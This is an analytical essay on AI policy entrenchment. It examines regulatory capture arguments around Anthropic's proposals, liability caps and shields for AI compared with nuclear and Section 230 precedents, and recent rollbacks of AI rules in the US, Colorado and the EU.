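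In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) prefer to set a maximum level of risk and have independent assessors estimate each company's risk. Their example is a limit of less than a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe a month, which would add up to about 11 percent over a year at the limit. A company could use any method that kept its risk below the limit, so the law would not have to specify today's safety techniques. But Lifland and colleagues accept that a hostile or incompetent government could misuse the system because the estimates are subjective.

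### The argument over capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for "the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". He later called the November principles "regulatory capture" too. Amodei had already acknowledged the charge in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he wrote that Anthropic had kept supporting well-considered regulation even when people accused it of capture.

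The usual reply, that large companies would bear the duties and small ones would be exempt, is largely right about start-ups. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, Obernolte says that the FRONTIER Act "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models". The reply works less well for companies just above the exemption threshold. If the duties cost every covered company $20 million a year, that would be 4 percent of revenue for a company earning $500 million from AI and 0.04 percent for one earning $50 billion. The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem by requiring verifiers only for the largest tier, which PRIA puts at more than $5 billion in revenue. For those companies, the same cost would be at most 0.4 percent of revenue.

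Other critics think Anthropic's proposals are too weak or too convenient for Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei has supported regulation "only of the sort that gives Anthropic a comparative advantage within the industry". He points out that Anthropic already does the testing and auditing Amodei wants to require. Exempting start-ups does not answer this objection, because the rules would disadvantage large rivals that had not yet built their own testing and auditing systems.

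Hashim thinks the October draft protected Anthropic's business interests, and quotes Mowshowitz's view that the company was "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about whether it could enforce them against everyone. This is closer to what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, where firms weaken rules instead of using them to exclude competitors. But Hashim also says the executive branch had already targeted Anthropic, and a company in that position might want a court to check the government even if it sincerely wanted strict rules.

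Karpf also says that Amodei thinks the industry can regulate itself, but this is an unfair reading of the November essay. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei as saying that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Not all large developers want these rules. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry complaints about the "aggressive auditing regime" in the draft preceding the FRONTIER Act. I think the evidence shows a company supporting rules it could comfortably operate under, which doesn't establish whether the rules are good.

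### Entry and assets

The history of trucking and taxis suggests asking whether a rule keeps competitors out, and whether it creates something that would lose value if the rule ended.

| Design | Effect on entry | What repeal could make worthless |
|---|---|---|
| Developer licence | Large if licences are scarce or slow to get | The licence, including any premium paid for a licensed company |
| Model approval | Testing costs and delay for every new model | Approvals of current models |
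| Power to block | Little, unless officials use it unevenly | Nothing that a company can sell |
| Private certification | A yearly cost for covered developers | The verifiers' licences and businesses |

A developer licence comes closest to a taxi medallion, but only if the government limits the number of licences. The 2023 framework set requirements but no quota, so any company that met them could presumably have obtained a licence. If a licence kept out enough competition to bring in an extra $100 million a year indefinitely, it would be worth $2 billion at a 5 percent discount rate. A rival might then buy a licensed company to get its licence, as truckers bought each other's certificates. A model approval that brought in the same amount for only one year, before better models replaced that model, would be worth about $95 million.

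The power to restrict models already in use would also affect companies unequally. A company that runs its model on its own servers can cut off access, but one that has published its model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) cannot recall the copies. Strictly requiring companies to be able to withdraw their models would therefore make it hard to release powerful models openly.

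Pacing rules could restrict entry more than any of these. One option from Lifland and colleagues would require companies to use perhaps 70 percent of their computation to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety work whose results they publish, leaving only 5 percent for everything else. A new laboratory has no customers to serve, so it could hardly comply without an exemption. Limits based on each company's past computation would favour existing companies, much as acreage allotments favoured people who were already farming.

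### Who would come to depend on the system

Licensed developers would have the most money to defend a licensing requirement, but their interests could change. They might value a licence that was hard to get and still want to abolish the tests that delay their own releases.

Evaluators have a simpler interest in compulsory evaluation, and they already have some support. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a writer from Fathom, which promotes private verification, says he and his colleagues developed the idea a decade ago and describes bills and pilots from California to Connecticut. IAPP's *A View from DC* reports that the June draft would have shielded verifiers from some liability, a protection they would also want to keep.

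Anthropic's framework would have governments help fund new evaluators and raises the possibility that a government agency could eventually replace them. Coate and Morris would predict that the evaluators would be hard to replace, because by the time the agency was ready they would have hired staff, built secure facilities and gained allies in Congress. They might defend good testing against hostile politicians, as Wansley hoped friendly interest groups would. But they would be paid for the amount of testing they did, not directly for safety, so they would have little reason to admit that a test had become useless.

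Consultants who prepare applications would prefer complicated requirements, no matter who granted approval. Agency staff would gain authority and a career. Under the June draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have licensed verifiers. A commerce secretary created CAISI, and the draft would have put it into statute, making it harder to close.

None of these proposals closely copies the dental boards, where practitioners decide who may compete with them. The 2023 framework called for an independent body with conflict-of-interest rules, and the FRONTIER Act puts a government official in charge of licensing. Evaluators could still come to resemble a dental board if those already licensed wrote the entry requirements for newcomers. They may also become too close to the developers. Karpf points out that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so an evaluator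 earning a fifth of that would eventually apply for one.

### Clauses that would matter later

A fixed-term licence makes its holder expect a review and lowers the price a buyer will pay, unless renewal is nearly automatic. Radio licences lasted only three years at first, but stations still became very valuable. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a time limit on a different provision, the preemption of state laws. After three years, states would have regained their powers, so companies that wanted one national rule would have had to return to Congress.

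Open accreditation lets any qualified evaluator join, which keeps the licence from becoming scarce. Fathom praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing competing verifiers and letting the government revoke a licence if a verifier's work is inadequate. The October draft was even more open, because evaluators could certify themselves. Hashim quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock's warning that auditors would then compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". Open accreditation therefore protects against one kind of entrenchment, but it can make the evaluations worthless if nobody checks their quality.

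It also matters who pays the evaluators. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the October draft would let developers pay their own evaluators if the payment was "not contingent on the evaluations' results". An evaluator could still lose its next contract over an unwelcome report, which could cost it a fifth of its revenue if it had five clients of equal size. Karpf compares the relationship to the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company before it collapsed. Anthropic's June framework has better safeguards, including a common industry fund, waiting periods before evaluators can take jobs with developers, and random assignment of highly rated evaluators.

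The framework generally does not grandfather models, or exempt those already on the market, because its risk reports cover all the models that a company offers to the public. But a developer must publish a system card, which describes a model's abilities and risks, only if the model is materially more capable than the developer's earlier models or has weaker safeguards. An established company could therefore release a mid-range model without a new card, while a newcomer with an equally capable first model would presumably need one. A system card costs little compared with training a model, but the same wording would matter much more if lawmakers later used it to decide which models must go through a long approval process.

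Finally, a statute can set the technical requirements itself or leave them to others. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, likes the FRONTIER Act because it has verifiers judge whether a company's safety framework is adequate and keeps detailed standards out of the law. This should make testing methods easy to update, although it gives verifiers a good deal of discretion. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the bill still includes a threshold of 10^26 operations in its definition of a frontier developer. The October draft went furthest in fixing details by statute. Under it, the government could block a model only if the model threatened a catastrophe involving a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control, and Congress would have to amend the law to cover any other kind.

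## AI liability: caps, shields and open-ended duties

Liability law determines who pays for accidents. A legislature can leave that decision to judges, who apply a general duty of care case by case, or it can limit in advance what certain companies owe. Companies protected by a limit then have a reason to defend it. Congress limited liability for nuclear power in 1957 and for online services in 1996, and both limits are still in force.

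### One accident under four rules

Suppose a developer sells an AI system that runs a town's water plant. The system adds far too much of a treatment chemical, which seriously injures 300 people and causes $600 million of harm. The chance of such an accident was 1 percent a year, and an extra test costing $2 million a year would have halved it.

Under negligence, the developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. One way to judge this is to compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent on average. Here the test would prevent an average of $3 million in harm a year (0.5 percent of $600 million), so a careful developer would have run it. If the harm occurs, the developer owes $600 million if it skipped the test and nothing if it ran it.

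Under strict liability, the developer pays even if it was careful, though in product cases the victims usually still have to show that the product was defective. A liability cap sets a maximum payment. If the cap is $100 million, the victims together recover a sixth of their losses. The developer also has less reason to be careful, because the $2 million test now saves it only half a million dollars a year in expected payments.

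A safe harbour protects a developer that meets stated conditions from liability. If the condition is to publish a safety plan and follow it, a developer that does so owes no damages, even if the plan left out a relevant test.

| Rule | Developer owes if it skipped the test | Developer owes if it ran the test | Does the test save it money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $600 million | Nothing | Yes |
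| Strict liability | $600 million | $600 million | Yes |
| Strict liability, $100 million cap | $100 million | $100 million | No |
| Safe harbour for following a published plan | Nothing, if the plan left out the test | Nothing | No, unless the plan includes it |

Strict liability without a cap costs this developer $5 million a year, counting the test and average payments. With the cap, the developer skips the test and expects to pay $1 million a year. The cap saves it $4 million a year, which is worth $80 million at a 5 percent discount rate. The losers from the cap would be the victims of a future accident, who cannot organise against it because they don't yet know who they are.

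### Can courts keep a rule up to date?

A duty of reasonable care sets no number that can go out of date, and a court can apply old law to a new product without waiting for a legislature. In 2026 a Munich court temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims about two publishers in the AI summaries above its search results. According to Techdirt's *liability* page, the court reasoned that a summary is Google's own content and not just a list of links. If the technology changes again, the next claimant can argue that the facts are different.

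This flexibility creates uncertainty for companies, which may not learn what the duty requires until they lose a case. In its March 2026 recommendations to Congress on AI, quoted by Digital Health Insights, the White House warned against "open-ended liability" that could lead to excessive lawsuits.

Litigation also creates its own interests. RAND estimated that companies and insurers had spent about $70 billion on American asbestos claims by 2002. Claimants kept about 42 percent of that, and most of the rest went to lawyers on both sides. A bill to replace the lawsuits with a $140 billion compensation fund failed in the Senate in 2006. Trial lawyers opposed it, but so did some of the companies and insurers that would have had to pay into the fund.

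AI cases could support a similar industry. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims by 52 attorneys general that its platforms harmed children. *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the case as part of a wider set of thousands of claims against social media companies. Lawyers who have learned to argue that an app's design is harmful can make the same argument about a chatbot. Insurers benefit from liability because it gives businesses a reason to buy cover, but they dislike losses they cannot predict, and some have begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

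Judges can be slow to change a rule, too. Under contributory negligence, which English judges established in 1809, people who are even slightly to blame for their own injury receive no damages. Most American states abandoned the rule in the later twentieth century, but four still have it. Maryland's highest court declined to drop it in 2013, partly because the legislature had repeatedly considered abolishing it and had not done so.

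These examples only partly weaken the case for relying on courts. Lawyers have a strong interest in keeping the right to sue and much less interest in whether reasonable care means this year's safety test or a better one, so the standard of care can keep changing even if the system of lawsuits is entrenched. Contributory negligence is a precise rule that saves defendants and their insurers money, so in practice it is much like a shield.

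### The nuclear liability cap

In the 1950s companies wanted to build nuclear power stations, but private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. A 1957 government study estimated that the worst accident might cause $7 billion of property damage. The Price-Anderson Act of that year required reactor owners to buy the private cover, added $500 million of government money and limited total liability to $560 million. The scheme was to last ten years, by which time lawmakers expected insurers to have enough experience to manage without it.

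Reactor owners have since replaced the government money with a shared pool. As the Congressional Research Service explains, each site must buy the largest policy available, which has been $500 million since January 2024. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large reactors pay up to about $158 million per reactor. With about 94 reactors and a 5 percent surcharge for legal costs, the total is

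500 million + (94 × 158 million × 1.05) ≈ 16.1 billion dollars.

The Price-Anderson Act limits what the US nuclear industry owes after an accident to the industry's insurance pool. Environment America's *Feds extend nuclear power subsidy*, which opposes the cap, puts the cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than $90 billion. The pool would cover less than a fifth of the cost of a similar accident. The group says taxpayers would pay the rest, but the act commits Congress only to deciding how to compensate the victims.

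| Renewed in | Until | Main change | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 1977 | Same cap | Insurers still had little experience |
| 1975 | 1987 | Owners' pool began to replace government money | Planned reactors needed certainty, and the industry could pay more |
| 1988 | 2002 | Pool raised to about $7 billion and linked to inflation | Better compensation after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl |
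| 2005 | 2025 | Most that owners must pay into the pool in one year raised from $10 million to $15 million per reactor | Encouraging the first new reactors in decades |
| 2024 | 2065 | Longer term and more cover for government contractors abroad | Certainty for expanding carbon-free power |

The original rationale for the Price-Anderson Act now only partly applies. Insurers have more than sixty years of experience with nuclear power, and the worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost them only about $70 million. But no single insurer could cover a disaster on the scale of Fukushima, and more experience will not change that. The act also helps victims by guaranteeing a large fund and making it easier to claim compensation without proving fault.

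It is less clear that the industry's lobbying kept the cap in place. Beyond Nuclear's *Biden approves extension of Price-Anderson Act* attributes the periodic renewals to the nuclear lobby and criticizes Congress for holding no hearing on the latest one. Congress put that renewal in a spending bill it had to pass to keep much of the government funded, so many members may not have thought about it. Other members wanted more nuclear power. E&E News quotes a supporter who said the act provided "the necessary certainty" for building it.

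The expiry dates were also a weaker constraint than they appeared, because reactors licensed before an expiry date kept their protection. Coverage for new reactors lapsed for about a year from 1987 and at times between 2002 and 2005, but hardly anyone was trying to build one, and the owners of existing reactors could wait for renewal.

Even so, renewal gave Congress regular chances to improve the terms. The cap was still $560 million in 1975, although inflation had nearly halved its value, but the 1988 renewal raised it to more than twice its 1957 value, adjusted for inflation. The American Nuclear Society's *Congress votes on Price-Anderson Act extension* notes that the nuclear regulator can also raise the insurance requirement for each site without a new statute. In 2024, however, Congress extended the act, postponing its next scheduled chance to bargain by forty years. Morgan Lewis' *Congress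 Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024) describes the renewal as "the change of a single number".

### The online shield

Section 230 has never had an expiry date. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a user's post because it moderated its message boards. The ruling gave other services a reason not to moderate. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, under which a service is not treated as the publisher of what its users write and does not lose this protection by removing posts in good faith. About 40 million people were using the internet then, and lawmakers wanted the new services to grow.

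Some of them grew enormously, including Meta, whose revenue reached $164.5 billion in 2024, nearly all from advertising shown around material that other people posted. A 2017 study paid for by a trade association for internet companies predicted that weakening such protections would eliminate 425,000 American jobs. Like the Jones Act's job figures, this estimate came from an industry with a lot to lose from a change in the law.

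Congress made an important exception in 2018, when it allowed lawsuits and state prosecutions against websites that knowingly helped sex traffickers. The Senate passed it by 97 votes to 2. The internet companies' association had opposed the bill but accepted it after senators narrowed the wording, and Facebook supported it. Large companies could afford to check more posts, whereas Craigslist closed its personal ads. Critics said the exception made sex workers less safe by closing sites they used to screen clients.

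Full repeal has made much less progress. In December 2025 Senators Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin, joined by eight other senators from both parties, introduced a bill to end Section 230 two years after the bill became law. Quiver Quantitative's *S. 3546* showed no further action on it by June 2026. A House bill would have ended the protection on 31 December 2026, but in February The Epoch Times' *Lawmakers, Parents Push to Make Suing Tech Firms Easier* reported that it was also in committee. When Medill News Service asked Senator Richard Blumenthal, a co-sponsor of the Senate bill, about its chances, he said he would like a vote on a different bill, which would protect children online without repealing Section 230.

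Courts have moved faster. In August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick, a critic of the ruling, argues on Techdirt's *section 230* page that the law was valuable mainly because it got weak cases dismissed early. A large company can pay for years of litigation, but a small forum may delete a lawful post to avoid the expense.

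This is a serious argument for keeping Section 230. If the law was meant to help a young industry, that reason no longer applies to companies like Meta, but if it was meant to stop websites from deleting anything that might lead to a lawsuit, the reason still applies, including to small sites and their users. The industry's defence of the law and the difficulty of agreeing on a replacement have probably both helped it survive. The Washington Times (2026) reports experts' warnings that platforms might respond to repeal by removing too much content or giving up moderation.

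### Shields proposed for AI

Section 230 covers material that someone else provided, so it may not protect a company from claims about what its own model writes. Several recent proposals would give AI developers separate protection.

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, is fairly narrow. It would protect AI developers from claims over their products' errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor, uses the product to serve a client. The bill's text, reproduced by US Congress, requires the developer to publish a model card describing the product and a specification of how the model is meant to behave, and to keep both up to date. Lummis' announcement of the bill says current law discourages investment by exposing developers to legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers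 to list training data* expects industry lobbyists to seek wider rights to redact these documents, while public-interest groups may want faster disclosure. The shield could therefore become broader without any change to the provision that creates it.

The Illinois General Assembly considered a much broader shield in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444. The bill would have protected frontier developers from liability for certain catastrophes unless the developer caused them intentionally or recklessly. It would have covered cases where a model caused or materially enabled at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or through autonomous conduct that would be a crime if a person did it. To qualify, the developer would have had to publish a safety plan, follow it before release and publish a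 report on the model.

The bill would have protected the developer after the 300 injuries if running the water plant so badly would have been a crime for a human operator. The shield would not have applied if the same mistake had injured 99 people and caused less than $1 billion of property damage. A developer could also have skipped the published plan and report if it did not foresee a material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way. This exemption would have helped established companies more than newcomers.

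OpenAI backed SB 3444, and Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The law professor Gabriel Weil called its approach "pretty indefensible" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). The bill had no expiry date, although it would have stopped applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements. A developer with a similar safety plan could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's code of practice, so changes to that code could have changed what Illinois required. The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee in May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*). Illinois instead enacted SB 315, the audit and disclosure law.

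The 2025 version of California's SB 813 tied a liability shield to private certification. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes the shield as civil immunity for harm caused by certified models, while the Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* calls it an affirmative defence, which a developer would raise after being sued. The certifiers would have served three-year terms, but those terms did not set an expiry date for the shield. According to CalMatters' *SB 813*, legislators later rewrote the bill around a state commission that would choose the certifiers, and a version became law in September 2026. The 2025 immunity is therefore not a reliable guide to current law. Bills for private verification have also appeared in other states, including Connecticut.

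The White House recommended in March that states not penalise developers when someone else uses their models to break the law. Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* compares this with Section 230, though the legal mechanism is different. The proposal would protect the water plant's developer if a criminal used its model to attack the plant, but not necessarily if the system itself made the mistake. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, identifies a grey area between these cases. A state might say it was punishing a developer for leaving out a safeguard, and the developer might reply that it was being punished for someone else's crime.

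The June draft of what became the FRONTIER Act would have made auditors immune from claims over losses from a model they had audited, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The draft left in place people's ordinary rights to sue under common law. An auditor earning a few million dollars a year might refuse to examine a system that could cause billions in damage without such protection, but immunity also gives a careless auditor less to fear. Capping liability at several times the audit fee would still leave auditors with money to lose.

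### Duties proposed for AI

The AI LEAD Act, which Durbin and Senator Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would make it easier to sue AI companies by treating AI systems as products. People could sue developers for careless design, inadequate warnings or broken express promises about the product. They could also sue under strict liability if the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous. Companies that deploy a system could be liable if they substantially modified or deliberately misused it. Hawley, in his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), compared AI to a toy car that breaks and injures a child.

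Courts would decide what careful design means, so the standard could change with the technology. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the bill would displace state law only where the two conflict, so states could also go further. The bill is less flexible about timing, because it would apply to lawsuits filed after enactment even when the harm happened earlier. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* raises concerns about fairness, because a developer can't retroactively redesign a product to meet a later law.

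In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing a "duty of care" that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. Rozen (2026) reports in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that the same bill would stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of those risks. If victims could not sue and only the government could enforce the duty, courts would have few cases in which to develop it.

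| Proposal | What could change or end it | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Developer loses the shield if it fails the disclosure conditions; Congress can change them | In committee in June 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Overlapping federal rules would end it | Back in the Assignments Committee since May 2026 |
| California SB 813, 2025 version | Legislature could change the shield; certifiers had three-year terms | Rewritten, then enacted in September 2026 |
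| White House recommendation | Depends on the bill Congress writes | No force of its own |
| AI LEAD Act | Courts would develop the standards; Congress could amend them | Still at introduction in August 2026 |
| Senate duty of care | Courts would hear challenges to government decisions | Under negotiation in September 2026 |

The RISE and AI LEAD bills will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and their lead sponsors are leaving the Senate. Democrats are preparing new liability legislation for the next Congress, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). They will control both houses, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

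### Europe's new product rules

The EU abandoned its attempt to write separate rules for AI liability. Its 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive would have helped victims prove negligence by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October. National law still mostly governs negligence claims.

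A new Product Liability Directive did pass in 2024, and member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects in products placed on the market after that date. Free open-source software developed outside a commercial activity is exempt. In the water plant case, the injured people would not have to prove carelessness. If a defect was likely but the technology made it too difficult to prove, the court could presume it existed.

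The directive also removes an old cap. The 1985 law it replaces let countries limit a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products with the same defect, as long as the limit was at least 70 million in the European currency unit of the time. Germany set its limit at €85 million, and Spain had one too. The cap lasted about forty years, until the law was completely rewritten. Few manufacturers had ever come close to the limit, so it was probably worth less to them than the nuclear cap is to reactor owners.

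The Commission must evaluate the new directive by December 2030 and every five years after that. Changing its text will require agreement between Parliament and the Council. In the meantime, courts will decide how much safety people are entitled to expect from an AI product, and that standard can change from case to case.

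## AI rules already changed, and who pressed for the changes

The EU dropped its AI Liability Directive before it became law, but governments have also cancelled, postponed or rewritten AI rules they had already adopted. The lawyers Loring and Ramsden (2026) write in *The Regulatory Tide Goes Out* that AI governance looked like a "one-way ratchet" in 2024. By April 2026 they were describing a retreat in Colorado, Brussels, Canada, Britain and Washington.

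| Rule | Legal form | Age when changed | Had the affected duties begun? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order on AI safety | Executive order | 15 months | Partly | Revoked |
| US chip diffusion rule | Agency regulation | 4 months | Mostly not | Withdrawn |
| Colorado AI Act | State statute | 15 months, then 2 years | No | Delayed, then rewritten |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | EU regulation, the equivalent of a statute | Nearly 2 years | No | Postponed by 12 to 16 months |

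### Two American rules that ended quickly

President Biden signed the executive order in October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to make developers report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Three states later adopted the same threshold. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation to require the reports regularly. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, and the department abandoned the proposal.

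The affected companies had not asked for the change. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) estimates that the regulation would have required about five companies to send the department one email every few months. When the department asked for comments, none of those companies opposed the basic idea, though OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes to the details. The burden was too small to give them a reason to fight the rule, and they had no reason to defend it because they gained nothing from it. The opposition came from conservatives who thought the Defense Production Act was the wrong legal basis, and from the Republican Party, whose 2024 platform promised to repeal the order.

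The Biden administration issued the chip diffusion rule in its last week in office to control where advanced AI chips went. The rule let close allies buy the chips fairly freely but limited how many most other countries could import. Nvidia, which sells most of these chips, campaigned publicly against the rule, and Microsoft wanted better terms for some friendly countries. Anthropic supported it and asked for tighter limits in places. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to start, the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule and would not enforce it.

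### Colorado's two-year argument

Colorado's May 2024 act covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Developers and users of these systems would have had to assess the systems' effects, run risk management programmes and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. According to The Colorado Sun (2026), Governor Jared Polis signed the bill and almost immediately joined its main sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, and the attorney general in promising to revise it.

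Axios' *Colorado lawmakers send new AI bill to the governor* (2026) reports that technology firms, venture capitalists and business leaders objected that Colorado's AI law would hold back innovation. Small businesses and school districts also faced rising compliance costs, according to Loring and Ramsden. The sponsors announced a compromise in August 2025, but it collapsed within days when business and technology leaders opposed it, according to The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law*. The main problem was a liability clause. The legislature instead moved the law's start date from February to 30 June 2026, according to KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers abandon special session effort to tweak AI law* (2025).

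The law's critics had therefore helped block a softer version of it. That would have been risky if the original law had then taken effect, but the delay removed the risk. Permanent farm law has the opposite effect. Nobody wants the old milk prices, so both sides have a reason to reach a deal.

Pressure from outside the state increased in 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Trump administration challenged Colorado's law in court, and a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). In May, legislators replaced the law in less than two weeks, by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. Under the new version, summarised in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), organisations must tell people when they use automated decision-making technology. After an unfavourable decision,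 they must explain the technology's role within 30 days and let the person ask for a human to reconsider. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

Colorado's new law drops the duty of care and the risk programmes. It also drops the bias audits and a provision that the Justice Department had challenged, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026). But it does cover simpler scoring and ranking software that many organisations had thought was outside the old law.

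Consumer groups and unions had defended the original law. By the end, supporters of the rewrite ranged from the American Civil Liberties Union's Colorado branch to the state's Chamber of Commerce, according to The Sum & Substance's *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing*. Representative Javier Mabrey voted for the rewrite because some regulation was better than none, but said it did "nowhere near enough" to protect people and promised to force more debates.

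The new duties start in January 2027. More than two years after Colorado passed the first version of its law, no company has had to comply with either version. In October the US Chamber of Commerce asked the state to delay the start until at least twelve months after it publishes its final regulations or, failing that, to allow a grace period or staggered start dates. Writing for the Chamber, Crenshaw (2026) argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that businesses cannot plan around the attorney general's informal promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations".

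### Europe stops the clock

The AI Act's high-risk duties apply to AI used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing, and to AI built into products such as medical devices. Duties for the first group were due to start on 2 August 2026. Euronews (2025) reported that in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Siemens, Philips and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission declined to offer a general pause, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. Within a week, 43 associations had urged the Commission not to delay or reopen the act, according to Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*.

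That November the Commission proposed a delay anyway, as part of the Digital Omnibus. The official reason, given in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), was that technical standards and national enforcement bodies were late, which made compliance harder than expected. The TIC Council, which represents testing companies, put much of the blame on national governments, telling Euronews (2025) that many had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. Their slowness in carrying out the law thus helped create the case for postponing it.

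The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment, because it considered the changes technical. It estimated that the proposal would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, European Parliament briefing). The later dates would account for €68 million to €204 million of this. Slightly more than half of the total would come from ending companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI.

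The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due. It postponed those duties to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review, and the duties for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. Reopening the act also let lawmakers tighten parts of it. They added a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, and kept a weaker version of the training duty that the Commission had wanted to drop.

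### Did the rules fall before anyone depended on them?

The changes mostly fit Coate and Morris's argument. They would expect weak resistance when nobody has yet spent much money adapting to a rule, and most of the affected duties had not started. The rules were also vulnerable because companies face the costs of preparing before a law takes effect, while a job applicant whom the law might protect from a biased system has not yet received any benefit to defend. Patashnik and Zelizer found the same weakness in other laws whose benefits arrive late.

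Businesses that check compliance were the main exception. Under the AI Act, independent certifiers must assess some high-risk systems before companies can sell them. BSI (2026), a British certifier with a Dutch branch that works under EU rules, said it was already investing in AI expertise and warned that an open-ended delay would discourage such spending. It also objected to a proposal that would stop certifiers from testing the training data of AI in certain products. The German testing organisations TÜV-Verband and DEKRA and campaign groups such as AlgorithmWatch signed an open letter, *Keine Fragmentierung der EU KI-Regulierung* (2026), which opposed moving the AI rules for high-risk products into separate laws for each industry.

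BSI's argument that delay leaves consumers exposed for longer is reasonable, and it also matches BSI's commercial interest. The certifiers did not stop the delay, but they got the fixed dates that BSI wanted instead of a start date that depended on when standards were ready. However, lawmakers chose the exact dates proposed by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, so the outcome is poor evidence of the certifiers' influence. Team-NB, the association of medical-device certifiers, says its members doubt that even the new dates leave enough time.

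The staff training duty does not fit the pattern, because lawmakers weakened it even though it had applied since February 2025. Perhaps it had created few defenders, since a company can run a short course without building anything that depends on the law.

Voluntary standards may be gaining defenders faster than the statutes. The US government's AI Risk Management Framework was optional when it was released in January 2023, but within 18 months it appeared in executive orders, state laws and contractors' requirements. Loring and Ramsden advise companies to build their compliance programmes around such standards because they outlast particular laws. Companies that follow this advice will want the next law to accept the work they have already done.

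### Does legal form predict the outcome?

The order and the agency rule disappeared completely, without a vote in Congress. The two statutes took longer to change and survived in a different form. This difference is expected, since more people have to agree to change a statute, and it fits Lewis's finding that agencies created by executive order end about twice as often as those created by statute.

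But the two federal rules also faced a new president who opposed them, so form was not the only difference. In Colorado, the same senator sponsored both versions and the same governor signed them. These four rules attract attention because they changed, so they cannot show how often AI rules change. Other rules have survived. The EU's ban on certain AI practices and its duties for general-purpose models started on time, and California's frontier law is in force.

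These four rules are even weaker evidence about entrenchment, which usually takes much longer. None of them was more than two years old when it changed. New York limited the number of taxi medallions more than seventy years before they sold for a million dollars, and in 1956 the wool programme would have looked like a sensible way to supply the army. The AI rules that matter most in 2050 may be ones that hardly anyone disputes now.

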